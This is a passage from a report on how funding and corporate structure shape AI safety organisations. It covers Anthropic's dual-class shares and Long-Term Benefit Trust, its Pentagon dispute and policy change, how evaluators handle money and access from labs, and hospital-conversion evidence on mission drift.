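|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff, founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
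| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N stock is the main limit on suppliers' votes. By Zinner's figures, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Their combined 28% is close to the 27% of OpenAI that Microsoft holds. If either firm sells to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally turn into Class A and gain votes, but only as part of the 49.9%. One of the published contracts reportedly caps Amazon's stake at 12%. Since Amazon owned more than that, it has either a waiver or a cap that counts something narrower than all outstanding stock.

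Class F gives the founders control of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that the founders would keep this control even if they gave away 98% of their own stock. Each has pledged to give away 80%. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share's vote. If they can't reach a majority, its vote follows that of the Class A holders. The share lapses if the holding company has fewer than three founders for 90 days.

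According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Special founder shares are common, and 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. They address the problem DeepMind had with Google, which as its sole owner could refuse its requests. They also prevent public shareholders from removing the founders, whether for being cautious or for being reckless.

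The trust is the more unusual part. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this form alone did not make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. The lawyers who designed the trust describe it as a supplement to the public benefit form in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They choose four of its seven directors, and the founders' share determines the other three.

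A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so neither can easily sell Anthropic alone. Amazon and Google would have far less power over such a sale than Microsoft had over OpenAI's restructuring.

Anthropic has separated control from charitable wealth more fully than OpenAI did. It put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. These shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price but carry no general votes. Anthropic's trustees hold a share that has no monetary value whatever they decide, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

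### Who can overrule the trust?

When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. But it did not publish the agreement that contained the details.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum writer loops (2026) searched the company's charter shortly before the listing and found no way for shareholders to override the trust. The trust's shares could be converted into ordinary ones only with its consent. Loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus about three weeks later.

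Mowshowitz writes that under the structure in the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the employees' shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Staff who leave for a competitor lose those shares. The override therefore depends on people inside Anthropic, and a supplier can't use it by buying more stock.

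Limiting these investors' votes protects well against pressure from Amazon or Google, but much less well if Anthropic itself wants to go faster. Many employees own Class A stock that would lose value if the board halted a major model. They could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and they would also have a formal vote. But they could use that vote to refuse to join the founders in weakening the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff had no legal means of protecting their charity in this way.

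The trust can also lose its board majority without anyone overruling it. One of its appointees resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors the trust had chosen and three it hadn't, with the chief executive entitled to break ties. According to loops' account of the board, the trust's appointees had held a majority for only about a month before the resignation, although the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors. The trustees could have restored that majority by filling the seat.

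### Doubts about the trustees

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on LessWrong, raised the possibility that the trust's agreement, then secret, would plainly show that the trust had no real power. A comment quoted there added that the agreement could leave trustees powerless even if its drafters meant well, because it is hard to oppose people with billions at stake. The first concern is somewhat weaker now that the agreement is public and the trust has chosen several directors. The second is harder to settle because the trust has never publicly opposed management on a major decision.

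Other critics doubt that the trustees would want to. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. None of the four made a career in AI safety, and the fifth seat is empty. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

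*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the harsher argument that investors influence Anthropic's governance, and that fundraising and competition shape its decisions more than its formal safety rules do. It also criticises the company for once putting secrecy and non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements. Those clauses matter here because former staff are among the few people who could tell outsiders whether the trust works.

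Defenders reply that advice from management is different from control. The founders may suggest directors, but the trustees decide, and they appoint their own successors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) makes clear that the trustees don't run the company or set its strategy. But a board majority can dismiss a chief executive, and general competence may matter a lot in a dispute like OpenAI's, which the directors lost partly because they handled it badly.

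Some lawyers would worry more about a trust that nobody could overrule. Fortune (2026) describes a law paper on the danger that guardians of a mission harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. According to the paper, Anthropic's model is preferable to OpenAI's. A vote to override trustees is useful if they become foolish or corrupt, but dangerous because people with a financial stake could use the same vote to remove trustees for doing their job.

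### Refusing the Pentagon

Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit is costly. Anthropic had already faced one such test that year.

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company until the 27th to allow all lawful uses. Amodei refused, saying that today's models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do for surveillance. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

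Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, as its annualised revenue was about $14 billion. It was in far more danger when Hegseth then declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously applied to foreign firms, and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all work for the Pentagon, so the order, read literally, would have cut Anthropic off from most of its compute.

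The formal order was narrower, and the cloud companies said they would keep offering Claude to their other customers. Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost the company several billion dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked much of the government's action later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that the dispute was still unresolved in June.

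Anthropic took a financial risk to keep a limit it had set itself, even though a competitor was ready to accept the business. The reasoning in the Gulf memo would have allowed it to give in. Its financial structure seems to have helped it refuse. It had raised $30 billion about two weeks before the deadline, and none of its suppliers could vote to replace the board. A lab with only three months of cash left might have held the same view and signed anyway.

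Anthropic also had commercial reasons to refuse. Many of its staff would have objected to giving in, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days. Amodei could not have counted on that popularity when he refused, and it would have made up for little if the suppliers had left. In May investors valued the company at $965 billion, so the dispute evidently did not do the lasting damage its finance chief had feared.

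### Changing the safety policy

On 24 February 2026, three days before the Pentagon's deadline, Anthropic weakened the best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which dates from September 2023, requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Under the original version, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to make it safe.

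The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of the strictest safeguards are now among the recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular reports on the risks from its models, with outside review in some cases. It would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

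Jared Kaplan, the co-founder responsible for the policy, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead. Another reason the company gave was that tests had been less decisive than it had hoped, so it often could not show that a model was clearly below a dangerous threshold. It also judged that no company could meet the highest security standard without help from governments, which had shown little interest in regulating AI.

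Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, welcomed the emphasis on public reports but worried that, with firm thresholds gone, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

The older promise may have been unwise. If Anthropic stopped and less careful labs carried on, the world might be no safer, depending on whether a safety-focused lab does more good at the frontier. But the founders knew in 2023 that they had competitors. The promise to pause was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when pausing was expensive, and the company withdrew it as that time approached. Anthropic had already made a smaller change in May 2025. About a week before releasing the first model covered by its security standard, it narrowed the standard to exclude some attacks by insiders.

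No supplier is known to have asked for either change. Competition is the simpler explanation, and Anthropic gives it openly. The same reasoning appears in its plans for slowing AI development. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company even if no other company does, but will take the other steps only if the rest of the industry does too. It has been firmer about how customers may use its models than about how fast it builds them, and building more slowly is what would put its revenue and contracts at risk.

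### Why $248 billion does not end the pressure

Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. Added to the $131 billion it already had, that makes roughly $248 billion, ignoring what it has spent or earned since the earlier count. Few companies have ever held so much cash. Its commitments are more than three times as large, though published totals vary a great deal:

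- **$269 billion** covers compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Rijo.
- **$417 billion** covers future leases of compute and infrastructure, the figure that Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, took from the October filing.
- **$518 billion** was the minimum for planned infrastructure spending over a decade in the earlier draft that Dina described.
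- **About $800 billion** is Mowshowitz's total for compute commitments in the October filing.
- **About $900 billion** is Zinner's total for all contractual commitments in the final prospectus, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure.

These figures overlap, so adding them together would double-count. Some cover only leases or only three suppliers, while others cover nearly everything, and the later documents may include newer contracts. The last figure and the $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026 are probably the most useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, multiplied by four, is $67 billion.

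By a rough calculation, Anthropic's cash might last about five years, or about three if revenue halved. This assumes that revenue otherwise stays at $67 billion a year, that costs other than compute are about $28 billion a year, and that the remaining $829 billion of commitments is spread evenly over the nine years after the first. With revenue at $67 billion, Anthropic would use about $32 billion of its cash in the first year and $53 billion in each later year.

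That is a comfortable runway, and the company may never need it, since revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. But the calculation leaves out any new commitments, and Mowshowitz expects some. If Anthropic halted sales for a year after a dangerous result, it would still owe most of the $70.7 billion.

Anthropic's suppliers are also becoming its lenders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. If $1 billion of rent went unpaid for five years, Anthropic would owe about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. But if Anthropic could not pay, Broadcom's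 claim would rank ahead of the shareholders', and neither the founders nor the trust could override it by voting.

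## How do evaluators and research charities face the same choice?

Evaluators and research charities need far less money than a frontier lab, but taking money from a lab can damage their credibility. People use an evaluator's report only if they believe it, and they may stop believing it when they learn that the lab paid. Anthropic did not take this risk when it sold shares to Google, since people use Claude because it works, whoever owns the company.

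Payment from a lab can make an evaluator's clean reports much less informative even if it changes no finding. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and an evaluator's test catches 80% of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. For a reader who trusts the evaluator completely, a clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. Now suppose the lab pays the evaluator, and the reader thinks there is a one in four chance that a paid evaluator would issue a clean report despite a bad result. The same clean report then lowers the chance only to about 9%, even though the evaluator did identical work. A report that the model is dangerous remains almost as credible, since few people would suspect an evaluator of inventing bad news about its own client.

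Readers have some reason to be suspicious, because studies in medicine and other fields have often found that sponsored research favours the sponsor.

### Five ways to depend on a lab

A lab that pays for an evaluation can hire someone else next time, and a lab that donates can stop. Labs also supply free compute, usually as tokens, the units in which they bill for using a model. This may save a lot of money for an evaluator that runs thousands of tests.

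Access to unreleased models is harder to replace, because only the lab that built a model can provide it. Many of the field's donors made part of their wealth by investing in labs. Even if a donor never mentions those investments, a charity's staff will know that criticising a lab could cost the donor money.

A rule against one kind of dependence often does nothing about the others.

### Should an evaluator charge the lab?

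METR refuses payment from labs, while Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming (covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend), generally insists on being paid.

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it declines gifts made by frontier-lab employees or at their direction, so an employee can't ask a fund to give instead. METR used to be less strict. Barnes once wrote that it would accept gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

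The stricter rule excludes people who care about the subject and have recently become very rich. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a conference talk by the head of the funding platform Manifund, predicted that billions of dollars of Anthropic and OpenAI shares would become available for safety work. METR can probably afford to refuse its part of this money, since it took in $5.4 million more than it spent in 2025. But it accepts what it calls significant free tokens from labs, which are effectively a gift because it uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could reduce this dependence by taking free tokens only to test the lab's own models and paying for the rest.

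Apollo Research argues that labs should pay a fair market price for evaluations, as companies do for inspections in older industries. Charging also stops charities from subsidising some of the world's richest companies. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and any other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a lab out of that lab's evaluation. The main weakness is that an evaluator may still worry about the next contract, even if its current fee doesn't depend on the result.

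Donations gave Apollo Research little security. At the end of 2024, it was still looking for donors who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024). In January 2026 it left its charitable parent and became a public benefit corporation, explaining that demand for its work was growing faster than a nonprofit could easily serve (Apollo Research, 2026). The new company raised money from investors and bought the charity's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer.

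Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second seat will be reserved. With two of the six votes, mission directors could object to a decision but not block it, whereas Anthropic's trust can choose a majority of the company's board. Apollo also plans to sell software that monitors AI agents, starting with companies at the forefront of building or using them. Some of the labs it evaluates could therefore also buy its software, and Apollo would have more to lose by offending them.

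FAR.AI, a research charity that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, accepts money from for-profit developers, but its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, limits this to 10% of total revenue. FAR.AI has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, although it will sign agreements that stop it from discussing tests of unreleased models.

The cap is more restrictive when money is short. If FAR.AI raised $18 million a year elsewhere, it could take $2 million from labs, but if that $18 million fell to $9 million, it could take only $1 million. FAR.AI is not short of money now. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters and reports that FAR.AI plans to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30. One of the five is the AI Safety Fund, which is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading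 labs. The cap also covers charities that act on behalf of developers, so FAR.AI has to decide whether the fund is one of them.

GovAI, a research group that studies how to govern AI, adopted a simpler rule of taking no donations from for-profit organisations. Personal ties remained, because its founder, Allan Dafoe, chaired its advisory board while working at DeepMind. GovAI therefore asked people with a moderate conflict of interest to stay out of the decision, and people with a strong one not to offer an opinion either.

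Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together to write guidelines, has relied on corporate money from the start. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM founded it in 2016. Corporate partners make charitable donations, and public-interest partners pay no dues. *Regulating Reality* (Leibowicz, 2025) acknowledges complaints that the organisation is too close to industry, but replies that most of its partners are civil society groups and that many of them want to work with companies. Leibowicz is not a neutral judge, because she worked on the projects she describes.

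Corporate donations do less harm to a body that convenes companies than to one that grades them. They also do less harm if they are unrestricted, meaning the charity can spend them on any of its purposes. A company then can't pick the projects, though it can still stop giving if it dislikes them.

| Organisation | Money it takes from labs | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, and none from frontier-lab employees | Free tokens and access |
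| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates, but no gifts from labs it evaluates | Repeat business and access |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of its revenue | A few large donors |
| GovAI | No donations, under its earlier published policy | One main donor |
| Partnership on AI | Charitable donations | Its corporate partners |

### What evaluators accept in return for access

METR's first tests of GPT-4 and Claude took place under non-disclosure agreements, and it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* argues against calling those tests audits, because METR lacked the access to do a proper evaluation and the labs had not formally agreed to act on the results.

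METR's terms have improved since. For the 2026 Frontier Risk Report, four companies let METR test internal models and see the models' reasoning. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control. A company could still hide an embarrassing detail by refusing disclosure, leaving METR to state a conclusion without the best evidence for it.

Access can also be too brief to be much use. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. A pilot that year offered much more access. According to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*, six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and prepare two public reports. Apollo also has the right to explain what those reports can and cannot establish, so readers can discount a reassuring result that rests on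 weak evidence. The arrangement may bring evaluators closer to the people they are judging, and OpenAI can decline to repeat it.

Refusing fees does not solve this problem, as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out in its account of METR. Labs have no general legal duty to admit outside evaluators. A well-known evaluator has some leverage, because a lab that suddenly shut it out would appear to be hiding something, but a new evaluator has almost none.

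### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the organisation approached several potential funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned these problems and could see most of the solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to name its funder publicly.

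Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. No model had scored more than about 2%. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%. Epoch AI did not publicly acknowledge OpenAI's support until then. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write the problems, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. Fortune (2025) reported that the dispute began when an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong.

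Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to that post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing its funder, and that openness with the mathematicians should have been non-negotiable. Epoch AI later wrote that the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. These accounts seem compatible, because Epoch AI could have mentioned a lab without naming it, as Besiroglu said it had done with some contributors but not all.

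Nobody has shown that the money changed a score. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the o3 result was genuine, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing the model on a set of problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen. Epoch AI was still preparing that set. OpenAI was advertising a score on an apparently independent test before the test's makers could confirm it.

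Some critics worried instead that, even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test small experimental models on them as often as it liked and keep whatever changes raised the score. Contributors who thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI might have helped speed up its development. One participant in the discussion accepted that risk but thought it mattered less than giving the public better information about AI's progress.

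Epoch AI's changes addressed most of the complaints. It published the terms of ownership and access, withheld from OpenAI the solutions to 50 problems, and promised to tell future contributors about sponsors before they started. It continued to work for labs, and lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic among its past or present clients. Before taking on work, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. Charitable funding, including a $70,000 grant for improvements in March 2025, now also supports part of the benchmark.

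Epoch AI could probably have negotiated better terms at the start. It had received $4.1 million in general support in April 2024, so it was not about to close. One commenter estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, which suggests Epoch AI might have been able to pay for a smaller version itself. OpenAI also had a reason to accept less secrecy, because a test that looked independent was worth more to it than one that later looked compromised.

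### Redwood's fall in donations

Redwood Research's revenue of $22,060 in 2024 looks like a collapse. The filings in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc* suggest something less alarming.

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $9.4 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
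| 2024 | $9,659 | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

A charity that depends on a few large grants can receive a lot of money one year and none the next. In 2021 Redwood received nearly six times what it spent. At the end of 2024 it had enough for about 2.2 years at that year's rate of spending, which would take it into early 2027 without another gift. Its net assets fell by only $1.8 million. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* emphasises the larger fall in its total assets, from $12 million to $6.5 million, but its liabilities also fell by $3.6 million.

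The cut in spending was much larger than the fall in reserves. At its 2023 rate of spending, Redwood's remaining $6.5 million would have lasted about six months. Some of the cut may reflect work that moved elsewhere. Redwood used to run Constellation, a shared office for AI safety researchers (*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*). Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas* identifies its former chief executive as the head of Constellation, and Open Philanthropy's *Constellation* records a separate $3 million grant to Constellation in June 2023. If Constellation took over the rent and office staff, Redwood would have stopped paying those costs even though they continued. The filings don't show how much of the cut in spending this explains.

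At least four technical staff left Redwood during 2023. Ryan Greenblatt, its chief scientist in 2024, now appears on METR's list of technical staff, so his expertise stayed in independent evaluation.

### Closures with and without a shortage of money

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for strict AI safety laws, ran out of money and closed in 2025. Earlier that year its director, Jason Green-Lowe, had appealed to the public for donations and warned that it would close without new funding within 30 days.

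A former employee's account, *And the need for more AIS advocacy work*, partly blames the Center itself, which hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members who disagreed with its direction. The account also blames funders for demanding more of lobbying groups than of research groups. In two years the Center held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills. The former employee admits that nobody really knows how much difference this made.

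The Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to make labs obtain licences, so a lab was hardly a plausible partner. Many foundations couldn't help either. The Center's legal form allowed more lobbying, but gifts to it were not tax-deductible, and foundations often cannot fund such groups. A merger might have saved its contacts in Congress, but the former employee knew of no other group developing such ambitious legislation. When that work stopped, the employee assembled the Center's internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor, which was useful but a poor substitute for a planned handover.

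Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's survival, closed on 16 April 2024 for mainly institutional reasons. It belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. More donations could not have solved that, because the institute needed a new host. GovAI, which began as a group within the institute, had already left in 2021 and taken its research programme with it. Other staff moved to different research centres, while Nick Bostrom, the institute's founder, left Oxford.

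GovAI was not fully independent at first. While it applied to become a charity, it relied on the legal status of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects and whose trustees had final authority over GovAI during that time. A host can therefore gain control over an organisation without funding it.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI and data science, came under pressure from the government, its main funder. It is not mainly a safety organisation, though some of its researchers work on AI's harms. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told it to concentrate on defence and national security and to change its leadership. He also suggested that the government might review the institute's funding, which was due to total £100 million over five years. In August some staff complained to the Charity Commission that the institute could collapse.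 Its chief executive, Jean Innes, announced in September that she would leave.

The institute kept operating and gave more weight to defence. It had already been cutting jobs and closing projects, including some on online safety and health inequality. It had other partners in universities and industry, but none could obviously replace a public grant of that size. Public money meant the institute did not have to depend on a technology company, but it also let a minister press for new priorities.

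### Can donors cause drift too?

An organisation that refuses money from labs usually depends on philanthropists instead, and sometimes on just one. Epoch AI has disclosed about $50 million in donations since 2022, around 96% of it from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving and its main backer, Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, supply 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research.

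Critics argue that a dominant funder can change a charity's direction without giving an order, because applicants learn what it likes and propose that. After Coefficient Giving declined his request for $1 million, the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, wrote that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The former Center for AI Policy employee also complains that large funders employ four times as many academic researchers as advocacy specialists, and so favour the kind of work their staff know. Both critics worked for organisations that failed to get the money they wanted, so they have direct experience of the problem but also a reason to blame funders.

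Personal and financial ties to labs strengthen the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that he had used his position there to influence grants. It also describes SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. SaferAI's main funder is Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor, and an Anthropic researcher advises it on its ratings. SaferAI ranks Anthropic first among twelve companies, but it has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which is hard to explain if it aims to please an investor.

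Some of these donors have funded work that could hurt their own investments. Moskovitz's gift to MIRI supports a campaign to halt the race that Anthropic is in. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, supported the Center for AI Policy more than once. These grants are evidence against the idea that donors simply protect their shares, though a donor may still overlook good projects for other reasons.

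Coefficient Giving says the field needs more funders, and it has tried to find some. In 2025 it directed more than $1 billion across all its causes and more than doubled the amount that came from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The new donors make Coefficient Giving less dependent on Good Ventures, but they are less help to a charity that Coefficient Giving has rejected, because the same staff may be advising them.

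Philanthropists can also be right to refuse funding, since a funder that never let a weak organisation close would have less to spend on better ones. A foundation also has no competing AI model to sell. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, call sustained funding from outside the industry the most valuable structural step towards independent monitoring of AI systems. A philanthropist's preferences are usually less damaging to an evaluator than a lab's money, because the evaluator is not assessing the philanthropist.

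A charity can limit the remaining risk by counting the people who decide on its funding rather than its donors. Five funders who take advice from the same few people could all withdraw in the same year. If one refusal could lead to that, the charity needs enough money in reserve to continue the work the first funder disliked until it finds another funder.

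## What do other sectors show about mission drift after a rescue or sale?

Only a few safety-focused AI organisations have sold themselves or taken a dominant partner, so it is hard to tell a pattern from an accident. American hospitals offer far more cases. About four in five are nonprofits, run by charities or government, and hundreds have become for-profit since the 1980s. Economists have used these conversions to measure mission drift.

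### Hospitals that became businesses

Hospitals usually convert as a last resort to avoid closing, according to Herpfer, Lin and Maturana (2024) in *Corporate Behavior When Running the Firm for Stakeholders*, so comparing care before and after conversion can mislead. If care is worse afterwards, it may have been getting worse for years. The comparison can also make the buyer look too good, since new money may pay for overdue repairs and hide the effect of the profit motive.

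According to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*, American nursing homes that switched from for-profit to nonprofit generally improved both before and after the switch. The new ownership can't explain the improvement before the switch.

Picone, Chou and Sloan (2002), in *Are for-profit hospital conversions harmful to patients and to Medicare?*, tracked hospitals for years before they converted. They studied 73,503 admissions of older patients to 3,645 hospitals, 133 of which became for-profit between 1984 and 1995. In the first two years after conversion, deaths rose, staffing fell and profits rose markedly. After that, the decline in quality was much smaller. Hospitals that gave up for-profit status showed no similar decline, so the upheaval of changing owners probably wasn't the cause. But only 2,592 of the admissions were to hospitals that became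 for-profit, and some of those admissions came before the conversion.

Their explanation is that a profit-seeking hospital will cut what patients can't see and spend on what they can, such as nicer rooms and food. Few people will trace a death six months after discharge to a test the hospital skipped. AI labs face a similar temptation, because customers notice when a model is slow but not when the lab has cut a week from its safety testing.

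A later study by Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha found no such harm. It compared 237 hospitals that converted to for-profit status with 631 similar ones that did not, according to HealthDay's *Hospital Conversion to For-Profit Status Ups Financial Margins* (2014). The converting hospitals' finances improved, with no difference in death rates or measures of quality. Harvard's *Hospitals converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014) adds that the share of poor and minority patients did not fall. One possible reason for the better result is that Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had begun to publish figures on hospital quality, which made some cuts harder to hide.

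Herpfer and colleagues address the selection problem most directly. Some states passed laws that made conversions harder, for instance by requiring the attorney general's approval. These laws changed a hospital's chance of converting for reasons largely unrelated to its own condition, so the researchers used them to separate the effect of conversion from the effect of already being in trouble. Their sample covers 5,064 hospitals from 1991 to 2019, of which 509 converted.

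Research on nonprofit hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership found clear mission drift. The converted hospitals spent less on emergency rooms, treated fewer patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) and cut back on social workers. They did more of the profitable kinds of surgery, and their patients were less satisfied. Nearby nonprofit hospitals saw more emergency patients and so bore some of the cost.

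Much of the work the converted hospitals cut had been required for their tax exemption. This suggests that the requirement had kept them to their mission at least as firmly as their managers' good intentions had. The hospitals also replaced doctors on their boards with people who had business degrees. Yet their overall profitability did not improve, because they now paid more tax and received less public support.

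The studies disagree about poor patients, and they cover different years and measure different things. Herpfer and colleagues' method is better for judging whether conversion caused the change, because matching similar hospitals can't remove differences that researchers don't observe. Their result still depends on the assumption that the laws affected patients only through conversions, which they tested in several ways but could not prove.

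Privatised government hospitals are a starker example, although they were not charities. *The Impact of Privatization* (Duggan, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 258 privatisations led to about 920 additional deaths a year and saved local governments $694 million a year, or roughly $750,000 for each additional death. Neighbouring hospitals absorbed most of the displaced patients but not those on low incomes, according to SIEPR, a Stanford University economics institute. Rivals tend to pick up the profitable work that an organisation drops. If a lab stopped doing safety research that earns nothing, its competitors would have little commercial reason to take it up.

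### Lenders that kept their small loans

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people. Many began as charities and became companies to raise more capital. Critics expected them to move towards richer borrowers, who take larger loans and cost less to serve.

A 2010 study by the economists Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm covered microfinance lenders in dozens of countries over eleven years. It found no general rise in loan size, which would have suggested a drift away from poorer borrowers. Loans did tend to grow when a lender's average profit or costs rose.

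But loan size measures only who gets the money, so it misses high interest rates. Compartamos, a Mexican lender that started as a charity, still made small loans to poor women when it listed on the stock market in 2007. It charged them interest of around 100% a year, including tax, and its early investors made a fortune. An AI lab could similarly keep its safety team at a fixed share of staff while giving the team less time before each release.

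### Research that companies pay for

Medical researchers have measured how a sponsor's money biases research, and evaluators try to avoid the same bias when they refuse or limit payments from AI labs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

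| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product | 1.27 times as often | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 times as often | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 times as often | 0.70 to 0.98 |

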